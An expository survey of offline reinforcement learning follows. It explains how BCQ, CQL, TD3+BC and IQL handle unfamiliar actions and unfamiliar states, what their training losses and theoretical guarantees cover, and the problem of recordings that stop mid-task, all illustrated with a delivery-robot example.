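# Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states in conservative offline reinforcement learning

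## Offline reinforcement learning and the two kinds of unfamiliar input

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from records alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting its behavior. An offline algorithm instead learns a rule for acting from a fixed set of past decisions and their results, and cannot test that rule until training is over. This approach is most clearly appealing where trials are expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where nobody would let a partly trained program experiment on patients, but treatment histories already exist.

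The drawback is that the learned rule will meet inputs for which it has no records. It may assign a value to an action that nobody tried in a recorded situation, or it may reach a situation that is missing from the records. Research has concentrated on unfamiliar actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that unfamiliar situations also harm performance and have received much less attention ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution").

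### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one time step, for example the position and speed of a delivery robot. An action a is what the robot does next. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

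A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The state value V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s, even if the policy would not choose it, and then follows the policy. Given an accurate Q-function for the best policy, the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, searching for that action at every step is impractical. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the Q-network (the critic) gives high values.

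The dataset D is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behavior policy β is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them. The support of the data is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that have positive probability under the data distribution. The support of β at a state s is the set of actions that β takes there with positive probability. Researchers often require the probability to exceed a small threshold instead of zero. For instance, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as supported at s only if its share of the recorded actions there exceeds some ε.

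### How a backup turns a gap in the data into a high value

Q-learning, the basic value-based algorithm, improves its estimates by repeating one update, the Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The right-hand side is the target. It combines a recorded reward with the algorithm's own current estimate of what the next state is worth.

Suppose the delivery robot's records contain a transition in which it drives forward along a corridor, earns a reward of 1 and arrives at a junction. The records include left and right turns at the junction, and the network has correctly learned that these are worth 5 and 4. Reversing there would be worth 0, but the robot never tried it, and with no data the network outputs 12. With γ = 0.9, the correct target for driving forward is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but the backup computes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. The error has spread from an action the robot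 never tried to one that is well represented in the data, and the next round of backups will pass it on to the actions that lead into the corridor.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error. Taking the maximum over actions biases the value upward even if the network's estimates for untried actions are not too high on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example in which all m actions in a state have the same true value and the estimates have random errors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The average error is zero, but the highest estimate exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is about 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. The paper also proves a bound for equally valued actions that doesn't require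 the errors to be random. If the errors sum to zero across the actions and have mean square C > 0, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

They also note that if every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions and the policy would not change. The harm comes from errors that differ between actions and states.

Their remedy, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to select the action and another to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the version most used with neural networks as a partial mitigation. Double Q-learning does not fill the gap in offline data, because both sets of estimates come from the same records, which contain no examples of reversing at the junction.

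In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) bound the total error after k rounds by the new error from that round plus γ times the largest error for any action at the next state. If each round adds at most d, the total can reach d/(1 − γ), which is 100 times d when γ = 0.99. The new error tends to be large where data are missing, because training never directly reduces it there.

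When learning online, the robot tries reversing, finds that it gains nothing, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even help online, because it draws the policy toward regions where more data would be useful. The robot can't try reversing while it learns offline, so nothing corrects the overestimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one setup, two agents learned from the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other performed worse in every trial. In another setup, an agent learned from a fixed set of expert data. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues (2019) saw the same pattern on a simulated running robot, where a policy had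 enormous estimated values but negative actual returns. Adding data did not fix the problem, which suggests that ordinary overfitting is not the explanation.

In the backup, the next state s′ comes from the dataset, while the next action a′ comes from the policy or from the maximization. Training therefore constantly evaluates unfamiliar actions but never unfamiliar states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) state this in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the policy may still meet unfamiliar states at test time. Levine and colleagues also note that a shift in states affects performance after deployment but not training. This probably explains much of the field's emphasis on actions, since an unfamiliar action can visibly ruin training while an unfamiliar state does not affect the training loss. The best-known methods (BCQ, conservative Q-learning, TD3+BC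 and implicit Q-learning) were all developed to address unfamiliar actions.

### Formal definitions

Mao and colleagues define an action a as out-of-distribution at a state s in the dataset D when it is outside the support of the behavior policy β, meaning β(a | s) = 0.

Out-of-distribution states are states not in the dataset. To say when they become a problem, let p(s) be the density with which the learned policy visits state s in the test environment, and let d(s) be the density of s in the data. The problem exists if, for some state s,

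p(s) > 0 and d(s) = 0.

The density p refers to the test environment, which need not be the environment that produced the records.

The definition of an unfamiliar action thus assumes a familiar state. Even if the robot has reversed thousands of times in the loading bay, reversing at the junction is still out-of-distribution. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL*, where they call such actions "inherently state-dependent". Mao and colleagues go further and restrict the term to states inside the data, because training takes place only at those states, so an action anywhere else cannot corrupt a backup.

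Ni and colleagues use a slightly different convention, under which every action at an unseen state is unsupported. The disagreement is only about labels. If the robot is in a car park it has never visited, the rule "choose only supported actions" does not apply under Mao and colleagues' definition, and no action satisfies it under Ni and colleagues' definition. Neither definition determines an action, but the policy network will still output one because it produces an output for any input.

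Mao and colleagues describe the resulting behavior as "uncontrolled", which is fair if it means that no part of the training objective was applied in those states. But the behavior is not necessarily bad, since a network may generalize sensibly from nearby states.

The sharp definition, under which a state is unfamiliar if it is absent from the dataset, works poorly when states are continuous. A deployed robot will almost never reproduce a recorded position and speed exactly, so nearly every state would count as unfamiliar. Using densities helps, but some authors instead measure familiarity by what the data can be used to predict. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) treats a state-action pair as known when a learned model is guaranteed to predict its outcome to within a chosen error. That guarantee depends partly on how much data lies close by. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible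 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a distance between states and assumes that knowledge transfers less reliably as the distance grows. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and the split into seen and unseen is a convenient simplification.

### How a deployed policy reaches an unseen state

Mao and colleagues describe several routes, which amount to four:

- **The policy's own actions.** Training rarely confines a policy perfectly to supported actions. The robot reverses at the junction and ends up somewhere no recorded run went.
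- **A new starting state.** Someone switches the robot on in a building or a corner that the records never used as a starting point.
- **Chance.** A supported action in a familiar state has an unusual outcome, such as a wheel slipping on a wet floor. With unlimited and sufficiently long recordings such outcomes would all appear in the data. Real datasets are finite, and rare outcomes are the ones they tend to miss.
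- **Outside disturbance.** Wind or a person pushes the robot off its course.

Ni and colleagues add that the environment itself may change after data collection, so that once-reliable actions lead to new places.

A perfect constraint on actions would close only the first of these routes, because a policy that copies supported actions can still reach states outside the data. A claim that a method "solves" distributional shift may therefore hold only for actions.

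A policy that leaves the recorded states may have trouble getting back to them. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about imitation, in which the learner has the correct action for every recorded state and errs in those states at a rate ε. Over a run of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one early mistake may carry the policy into states where the low error rate no longer holds, and it may stay there for the rest of the run. If the learner can also gather correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a run of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring a constant, the bound falls from 1,000 mistakes, which is every step of the run, to one. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often trained policies leave the data, although Mao and colleagues did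 observe this with conservative Q-learning and TD3+BC on a simulated runner.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers describe most of these methods as conservative or pessimistic, and the word covers at least three different things.

"Conservative" can refer to a low value estimate, which is how Kumar and colleagues (2020) use the term. Conservative Q-learning trains a Q-function under which the policy's expected value is, given suitable settings, no higher than its true value. This property of the estimate does not by itself describe how the policy behaves.

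It can also mean choosing actions in familiar states that avoid leading to unfamiliar ones. In MOReL, for example, Kidambi and colleagues learn a model of the environment and alter it so that any state-action pair for which the model may be inaccurate leads to an artificial state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. A policy trained in this altered model loses reward when it reaches such a pair, so it has an incentive to stay where the model is accurate.

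Finally, it can mean a cautious action, which the policy takes to limit possible harm once it is already in an unfamiliar state. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that identify unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help instead of acting. Stopping or switching to a safe default would also count. Which action is cautious depends on where the agent is. Stopping on a level crossing, for example, is dangerous.

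A robot can avoid unfamiliar places without being cautious once it is in one, and the reverse is also possible. One robot might reliably keep away from the door to the car park but drive at full speed if somebody pushes it through. Another might wander out carelessly, then stop and call for assistance. The critic's estimates for the car park could be low in both cases.

Researchers often switch between unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states without saying so. Ni and colleagues say conservatism is meant to keep policies "safe and robust under limited support", and later note that conservative objectives rarely train a policy explicitly on out-of-distribution states, where it may become brittle. Both statements are reasonable, but they leave open whether a low value estimate also makes a policy avoid unfamiliar states, and whether it makes the policy act cautiously once it is in one.

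## What the training objectives of BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL constrain

Each of the four methods trains its networks by minimizing a loss, which is an average error over examples from the dataset D. What the delivery robot has learned about the car park depends first on whether any of those examples come from similar places, so the formulas below show which states and actions each average covers. "Over (s, a) in D" means recorded states with the actions recorded there. "Over s in D, a from π" means recorded states with actions that the policy proposes, which the robot may never have tried.

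The methods date from 2018 to 2021, and some are now used more than others. IQL is still in regular use, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) both present it as background. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC "a de-facto standard baseline", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as "a simple and strong baseline". The evidence that CQL is still in use is a little weaker. Mao and colleagues compared their own method with it in 2024, and Shams (2026), in *SegBench-GC*, mentions it alongside IQL as background but doesn't test it. BCQ seems to have dropped out of comparisons early. Neither *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021), which introduced TD3+BC, nor *Offline Reinforcement Learning with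 Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), which introduced IQL, tested its method against BCQ.

### BCQ: choosing among imitated actions

BCQ stands for batch-constrained deep Q-learning ("batch" is an older word for a fixed dataset). Fujimoto and colleagues first defined a policy as batch-constrained if every state-action pair it can reach is in the dataset, which covers states as well as actions. With continuous states a program can't check this directly, so they assumed that the probability of an action given the state, under the data, is a good enough measure of similarity to the dataset. This measure doesn't show whether the state itself is familiar, because the probabilities of all actions add up to one in every state, including the car park.

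The algorithm has four networks. One is a generative model G that imitates the recorded actions. It is a variational autoencoder, which during training compresses each recorded action into a short random code z and then reconstructs the action from the state and the code:

loss of G = average over (s, a) in D of [ (a − G(s, z))² + c · KL ]

The squared term measures the reconstruction error. The KL term, with a small weight c, measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard normal. Penalizing this distance keeps the two distributions close, so after training BCQ can draw a code at random, feed it to G with a state, and get a plausible action.

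A perturbation network ξ then adjusts each generated action by at most Φ in each dimension, so that the policy can improve somewhat on what it imitates. Training adjusts ξ to maximize

average over s in D, a from G of Q₁(s, a + ξ(s, a)).

The last two networks are critics, Q₁ and Q₂. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), BCQ generates and perturbs ten candidate actions aᵢ at s′ and computes the target

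y = r + γ · max over i of [ 0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · max(Q₁, Q₂) ],

with both critics evaluated at (s′, aᵢ). Each critic minimizes the average over D of (y − Q(s, a))². At the junction, a well-trained G proposes left and right turns and hardly ever proposes reversing. The false value of 12 for reversing then stays out of the maximum.

Fujimoto and colleagues say that weighting the lower critic more heavily "penalizes states which are unfamiliar". If the critics give 12 and 2 for a candidate, the formula yields 4.5, while a plain average would be 7. Critics tend to disagree where data are sparse, so the weighting discourages actions that lead to rarely recorded states. But s′ always comes from a recorded transition. If no recorded transition ends in the car park, it never enters a target, and the penalty can't apply to it.

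Suppose somebody pushes the robot into the car park. BCQ draws ten codes, clips them to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 "to limit generalization beyond previously seen actions", and decodes them into ten actions. The perturbation network adjusts these, and the robot takes the one that Q₁ scores highest. BCQ therefore still filters actions here. The limit Φ also holds, because it is part of the perturbation network's final layer and doesn't depend on training.

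G learned to imitate actions only at recorded states, so its proposals in the car park are extrapolations. They may resemble sensible driving or full-speed corridor driving. If none of the ten proposals is close to stopping, the robot cannot stop, whatever value the critic assigns to stopping. G is not fully reliable even in familiar states. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that G had failed to produce actions like those in the data.

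### CQL: lowering the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning leaves the policy unconstrained and changes the critic instead. Kumar and colleagues (2020) add a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

loss of Q = α · average over s in D of [ average over a from μ of Q(s, a) − average over a from β of Q(s, a) ] + ½ · average over (s, a, s′) in D of (Q(s, a) − y)²

Here μ is a distribution over the actions whose values the penalty lowers, β is the behavior policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The target y is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the policy's own actions at s′. The penalty also raises the values of recorded actions. Removing the term that raises them reduced the average return on one Hopper dataset from 1,866 to 1,028.

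The most common version picks μ to be the worst case. It chooses the distribution that makes the expected Q-value as large as possible, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the penalty becomes

α · average over s in D of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average over a from β of Q(s, a) ].

The log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the maximum. At the junction, the estimates are 5 for left, 4 for right and 12 for reversing. If the records contain the two turns equally often, the log-sum-exp is 12.001, the average for recorded actions is 4.5, and the penalty is about 7.5α. The penalty's slope with respect to each Q-value is α times the difference between the action's softmax probability and its frequency in the data, which is close to +α for reversing and −0.5α for each turn. A training step on the penalty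 therefore lowers the estimate for reversing and raises the estimate for each turn by about half as much.

Adding 100 to all three values would change neither the penalty nor its gradients. The penalty compares actions within one recorded state, so it doesn't by itself give any state a low value. The theorem that CQL underestimates the policy's value also depends on the Bellman term.

With continuous actions, the sum cannot be computed exactly, so the algorithm estimates it from ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy at each state. CQL therefore trains its critic across the whole range of actions, but only at recorded states. Kumar and colleagues restricted μ to the dataset's states because the backup never evaluates Q-values at any others, although the policy may encounter other states at test time.

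The strength of CQL's penalty also varies. In the version that tunes α automatically, a threshold sets how large the gap in values may be before α rises. With a threshold of 2, α rose into the millions in some runs, and Q-values fell as low as about −1,000,000. A threshold of 10 suited the simulated walking and running tasks, but on several datasets of human demonstrations, Q-values still grew above 1,000,000.

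The actor has its own objective. Training adjusts it to maximize

average over s in D, a from π of [ Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) ],

where the second term rewards some randomness. In the car park, the basic continuous-action version runs only this actor. It learned to choose high-valued actions at recorded states, under a critic whose penalty applied at recorded states. Neither the penalty nor the critic takes part in the decision.

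In two cases, CQL's critic does influence which action is taken in an unfamiliar state, although training never compared actions there. For discrete actions, as in Atari games, CQL has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest Q-value. For continuous actions, Fujimoto and Gu found that the published code samples several actions from the policy during evaluation and takes the one the critic scores highest. When they removed this step together with several other implementation changes, performance dropped sharply on many tasks, but the test doesn't show how much this step contributes.

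### TD3+BC: staying near the recorded action

Fujimoto and Gu wanted the smallest change that would make an online algorithm work offline. They took TD3, an actor-critic method with two critics, and added an imitation term to the actor's objective ("BC" stands for behavior cloning, the plain imitation of recorded actions). The actor π now maximizes

average over (s, a) in D of [ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ].

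The first term favors actions with high Q-values, and the second keeps the policy's action close to the one recorded in that state. Their balance depends on the scale of the rewards. If actions run from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per dimension, whereas Q-values might be in the hundreds. So λ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value in the current sample of data. Changing the constant to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, while 1 (closer to imitation) and 4 (closer to ordinary reinforcement learning) hurt performance on some tasks.

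TD3+BC trains its critics as TD3 does. Their target uses the lower of the two critics' estimates for the actor's action at s′, with no extra penalty for unfamiliar actions. The critics are partly protected from such actions only because the actor stays close to the data.

Squared distance is a cruder constraint than BCQ's generative model. Suppose the junction records contain equal numbers of hard left turns (−1) and hard right turns (+1). The imitation term alone is smallest at 0, an action that drives straight into the wall and never appears in the records. The value term may pull the actor toward one of the turns, but the imitation term does not distinguish a common action from one that lies between two recorded actions.

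In the car park, the robot runs only the actor, not the critics. The imitation term no longer applies, because there is no recorded action to compare with the actor's. The robot still scales its inputs as TD3+BC does in training, subtracting each feature's dataset average and dividing by its standard deviation. If recorded speeds average 1 meter per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, a robot rolling down a ramp at 3 meters per second gives the actor an input of 10. That input correctly reflects how unusual the speed is, but the actor never learned how to respond to it.

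Fujimoto and Gu noticed a possible symptom of unfamiliar states. They ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. Policies trained online with TD3 varied little, but policies from every offline method they tested sometimes did far worse in one episode than in the others. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so random action choices don't explain its bad episodes. They suggested poor generalization to unobserved states, which is plausible, but they didn't check whether the bad episodes reached states outside the data.

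### IQL: learning only from recorded actions

BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC all evaluate some actions that nobody took and then limit the damage. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating them while it learns its values. Kostrikov and colleagues train a state-value network V alongside the critic Q:

loss of V = average over (s, a) in D of | τ − 1[u < 0] | · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss of Q = average over (s, a, s′) in D of (r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

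The first line is expectile regression. The factor 1[u < 0] equals 1 when V is above Q and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, and V settles at the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, an error with V below Q is weighted nine times as heavily as an equal error with V above Q, so V moves up toward the value of the best recorded action.

At the junction, left is worth 5 and right is worth 4, and the records contain both equally often. V is then 4.5 for τ = 0.5, 4.7 for τ = 0.7 and 4.9 for τ = 0.9, and it approaches 5 as τ approaches 1. The network's false estimate of 12 for reversing never affects V, because no record contains that action. With τ = 0.9, the backup for driving down the corridor is 1 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 5.41, close to the correct 5.5.

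*From Suboptimal to Optimal* describes IQL's expectile as giving "more conservative value estimates" than a simple average. This is backwards, since the expectile (4.7) is higher than the average (4.5). IQL is cautious only compared with a maximum over all actions, recorded or not, and its loss has no term that pushes values below their true level.

IQL trains Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes, and V then takes the expectile over actions only. Kostrikov and colleagues rejected applying the expectile directly to the backup targets, without a separate V, because a high target may reflect a lucky outcome and not a good action. If the robot skidded on a wet floor and happened to arrive early, the expectile would raise the estimated value of its action because of the skid.

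IQL relies on generalization even at recorded states. When states are continuous, most of them occur only once in the dataset, with one action, so V can estimate an upper expectile over several actions only because the network gives similar values to nearby states.

The policy comes from a separate step, advantage-weighted regression, which maximizes

average over (s, a) in D of exp( k · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s).

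This is imitation that gives better actions more weight. With τ = 0.7 and k = 3, the settings for simulated walking and running, the left turn gets a weight of 2.46 and the right turn 0.12, so the policy imitates the left turn about twenty times as strongly. Actions that are not in the records get no weight.

In the car park, IQL runs only its policy network, not Q or V. That network was trained to imitate recorded actions at recorded states, and the weights that favored good actions during training were computed only for recorded state-action pairs. The policy outputs a normal distribution over actions. Its mean depends on the state, but in the original implementation its standard deviation is the same in every state, so the distribution's width can't be used to detect unfamiliar states.

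Some later versions of IQL lose part of its protection against unfamiliar actions. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists an alternative policy step in the style of TD3+BC, which maximizes the critic's value for the policy's own actions and adds an imitation term. The values are still learned only from recorded actions, but the policy step uses the critic's estimates for actions that may not be in the data.

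### When a recording stops mid-task

The claim that a backup never queries unseen states does not hold for the last state of a recording that stops before the task ends. A transition (s, a, r, s′) trains the critic at s and uses its estimate at s′. Usually s′ is also the start of the next transition, so the critic is trained there too. The last s′ of a recording has no next transition. If the task ended there, its future value is zero and the backup needs no estimate. If the recording stopped because of a time limit or a full disk, the backup needs an estimate at a state where no loss term trained the critic.

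Suppose the operators always stop recording when the robot reaches the car park door. The doorway then appears in the data only as a final s′. If the critic happens to output 12 for some action there, every recorded approach to the door receives an inflated target, and the policy learns to head for the edge of the data instead of avoiding it.

Fujimoto and colleagues define a condition, coherence, that rules this out. A dataset is coherent if every next state is either terminal or also occurs as a starting state. They say that data collected in trajectories satisfy this trivially, but trajectories that end at a time limit don't, unless the final state also occurs elsewhere as a starting state. Their code doesn't treat time limits as termination, so BCQ uses the estimated values of these final states.

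*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies how much harm this can do in methods that learn a model of the environment and train on short simulated runs inside it. Some states can only be reached on the last step of a run, so their values are used as targets but never updated. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true environment, existing methods failed completely on most tasks, although the simulated data no longer contained any errors. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of these states alone fixed the problem. The agent also appeared to favor actions leading to those states. An error in the value of such a state shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back, so with γ = 0.99 an error of 10 still adds about 9 to the value ten steps earlier and 3.7 to the value a hundred steps earlier.

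Sims and colleagues judge the problem possible but "uncommon in practice" for methods that learn directly from recordings, including the four here. This seems right for the usual benchmarks. A simulated runner at step 1,000 is in the middle of a stride much like thousands of others, so the endpoint is fairly familiar even though it is missing from the list of starting states. The car park door is different because every recording stops there, so none shows what follows.

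Setting the endpoint's value to zero is a poor solution. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that when only a time limit ended the episode, learning should still use the estimated value, because more rewards would have followed. Shams measured the effect of ignoring this in maze tasks, using a learner that adds up several recorded rewards before using an estimated value. He marked 35,000 artificial cuts in otherwise continuous recordings. The learner's success rate was 39.1% when it kept using the estimated value at each cut and 19.1% when it treated the cuts as final. Rewards in these tasks are negative until the agent reaches its goal, so a value of zero makes an arbitrary cut look like reaching the goal.

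Shams trained with only three random seeds, but a second learner on a puzzle task showed a larger gap, 58.5% against 0.27%. One-step IQL doesn't use these artificial cuts, so they can't affect it. In his data the recording continued after each cut, so the network had trained on the state at the cut. The experiment therefore measures the harm from setting the value to zero, but not the harm from relying on a value at a truly unseen state. Deleting the last transition doesn't help, because the state before it becomes the new endpoint.

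The four methods are exposed to value errors at the endpoint s′ to different degrees. CQL's penalty and TD3+BC's imitation term apply at starting states, so neither acts directly at s′. BCQ generates candidate actions at s′ with a model that was never trained on that state. IQL uses V(s′), which takes no action as input, so its target involves no search over actions that could select the largest overestimate. V(s′) may still be wrong, and the data contain nothing to correct it.

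### What the losses leave open

A loss specifies which inputs training uses and what it rewards there, but not what the network outputs on other inputs. Two policy networks that agree at every recorded state get the same score from every actor objective above, even if one stops in the car park and the other accelerates.

If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, entries for unseen states would keep their initial values. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training at recorded states also changes its outputs at unseen ones, such as the car park, but the loss doesn't determine whether those outputs rise or fall.

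Limits built into the architecture are easier to rely on than terms in a loss, because they hold for every input. BCQ's limit Φ and IQL's fixed spread are both examples, but neither makes an action safe.

In the table below, every constraint in the second column except BCQ's limit Φ comes from training at recorded states.

| Method | What ties actions to the data | What chooses the action in an unseen state | What remains of the constraint there | Value used where a recording stops mid-task |
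|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Candidates from a generative model, adjusted by at most Φ | Generative model, perturbation network and one critic | The filter still runs, but on extrapolated proposals | Best of ten generated actions, weighted toward the lower critic |
| CQL | Penalty that lowers high-valued actions relative to recorded ones | Actor; also the critic in the published code, and the critic alone for discrete actions | No active part | Critic's estimate for the policy's actions |
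| TD3+BC | Squared distance from the recorded action | Actor | No active part | Lower of two critics for the actor's action |
| IQL | Values from recorded actions, then weighted imitation | Policy network | No active part | V(s′), with no search over actions |

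## What the theoretical guarantees cover

Most theorems about these methods bound either a value estimate or the expected return, which is the average total reward over many runs. Neither kind of bound determines the action in a particular unseen state, so these theorems, like the losses, do not determine how the robot behaves in the car park.

### CQL's bounds on values

Kumar and colleagues prove their Theorem 3.1 for a simpler penalty than CQL normally uses, one that lowers values without also raising those of recorded actions. If the penalty strength α is large enough, then with high probability

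Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a) for every state s in D and every action a,

where Q̂ is the learned estimate and Q is the true value. The bound covers every action, but only at recorded states. To simplify the derivation, Kumar and colleagues also assume that every action appears at least once at every recorded state. The robot's records break this assumption, because it never reversed at the junction.

Theorem 3.2 covers the usual penalty, in the case where it lowers the values of the learned policy's own actions. Let V̂(s) be the average of Q̂(s, a) over those actions. With high probability, for every state s in D,

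V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · (total penalty from s onward) + (total sampling error from s onward).

Both totals run over the states that the policy goes on to visit, with later steps discounted. The penalty at a single state is

Σₐ π(a | s) · ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 ).

Suppose the robot had reversed on 10% of its visits to the junction, turned left on 45% and turned right on 45%. The penalty would be 0 for a policy that copies these frequencies, 1.2 for one that always turns left and 9 for one that always reverses. The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy's action frequencies differ from the recorded ones, not on how unusual the state is.

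This bound holds only for the average over the policy's actions. If the policy turns left and right equally often, and a left turn is worth 5 and a right turn 4, the true average is 4.5. Estimates of 3.5 for left and 5 for right satisfy the bound because they average 4.25, but they overvalue the right turn and wrongly rank it above the left.

The sampling error at a state shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to it. For a state with no visits, Kumar and colleagues substitute a very large constant, at least twice the highest possible return. An unseen state therefore weakens the bound by allowing a larger overestimate. In their formula for a sufficient α, they take a maximum over recorded states only, so they seem to assume that the policy doesn't leave those states.

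Two further theorems in the paper also cover only states in the dataset, although they are stated "for all s". One extends the lower bound to a policy that changes slowly during training. The other shows that CQL widens the gap in value between recorded actions and the actions it penalizes. Both use β(a | s), the recorded frequency of action a in state s, which Kumar and colleagues define only at states in the dataset. The car park is not one of those states, so the theorems don't cover it.

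The basic proofs assume a separate, exact value for each state-action pair. Kumar and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 to linear functions and to neural networks, using an approximation that treats a network's training as nearly linear. They also tested the bound on three tasks, where CQL's average estimate was below the policy's actual return. They averaged the estimates over dataset states, so this test doesn't show whether values are low in other states.

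### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm whose penalty does extend to unseen states. Each run lasts H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm works backward from the last step. At each step it estimates the Bellman backup from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and clips the result to between 0 and the number of steps left. The policy takes the action with the highest resulting value.

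The penalty Γ(s, a) must be an uncertainty quantifier, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated backup for all state-action pairs and all steps at once. If the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each pair, the penalty in the car park is so large that every action gets a value of 0, and the algorithm may take any of them.

A single decision shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the robot has turned left 100 times for an average reward of 5, and has tried a shortcut once for a reward of 6. The shortcut's true average is only 3. An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest observed average takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 2/√N after N tries, the left turn scores 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 and the shortcut scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the robot turns left. Jin and colleagues call the mistake made without the penalty a spurious correlation,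 because the lucky error that inflates the shortcut's estimated reward also leads the algorithm to choose it.

When the penalties are valid, the chosen action is worth at least its penalized score. That score is at least as high as the best action's penalized score, which is below the best action's true value by at most twice the best action's penalty. This guarantees that the loss from choosing wrongly is at most 2Γ(best action), which is 0.4 if the left turn is best and 4 if the best action is one the robot tried only once.

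For whole runs, Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy's loss, compared with the best policy π* from the same starting state x, satisfies

loss(x) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ],

where the expectation is over the states and actions that π* visits after starting from x. The penalties along the learned policy's own path drop out, because pessimism keeps the algorithm from overestimating its own policy. What remains is the risk of undervaluing the best policy, which depends on how well the data cover that policy's path. Records from anywhere else neither raise nor lower the bound.

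If states are discrete and the environment is deterministic, each penalty is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the best policy's action appears in the data at that state and step. With 99 records, the penalty is a tenth of what it would be with none. With no records, a valid penalty has to allow for nearly any return, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The theorem formally applies to every starting state, but it gives no useful assurance for one in the car park.

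No algorithm can remove this dependence on coverage. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is some environment and dataset where its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the same sum with the penalty's scaling factor left out. Their upper bound is therefore nearly the best possible in the worst case.

### Single-policy coverage and expected return

Later work states the same idea without a specific penalty. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define a policy's return J(π) as its expected discounted reward when the first state comes from a fixed starting distribution d₀. Let dᵖ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a comparison policy spends at a state-action pair after starting from d₀, and let dᴰ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data distribution. Single-policy coverage means that some finite number C satisfies

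dᵖ(s, a) ≤ C · dᴰ(s, a) for every state-action pair.

If left turns at the junction make up 8% of the comparison policy's steps and 2% of the data, C must be at least 4. If the comparison policy spends even 0.01% of its steps in a car park that has probability zero under the data distribution, no finite C exists.

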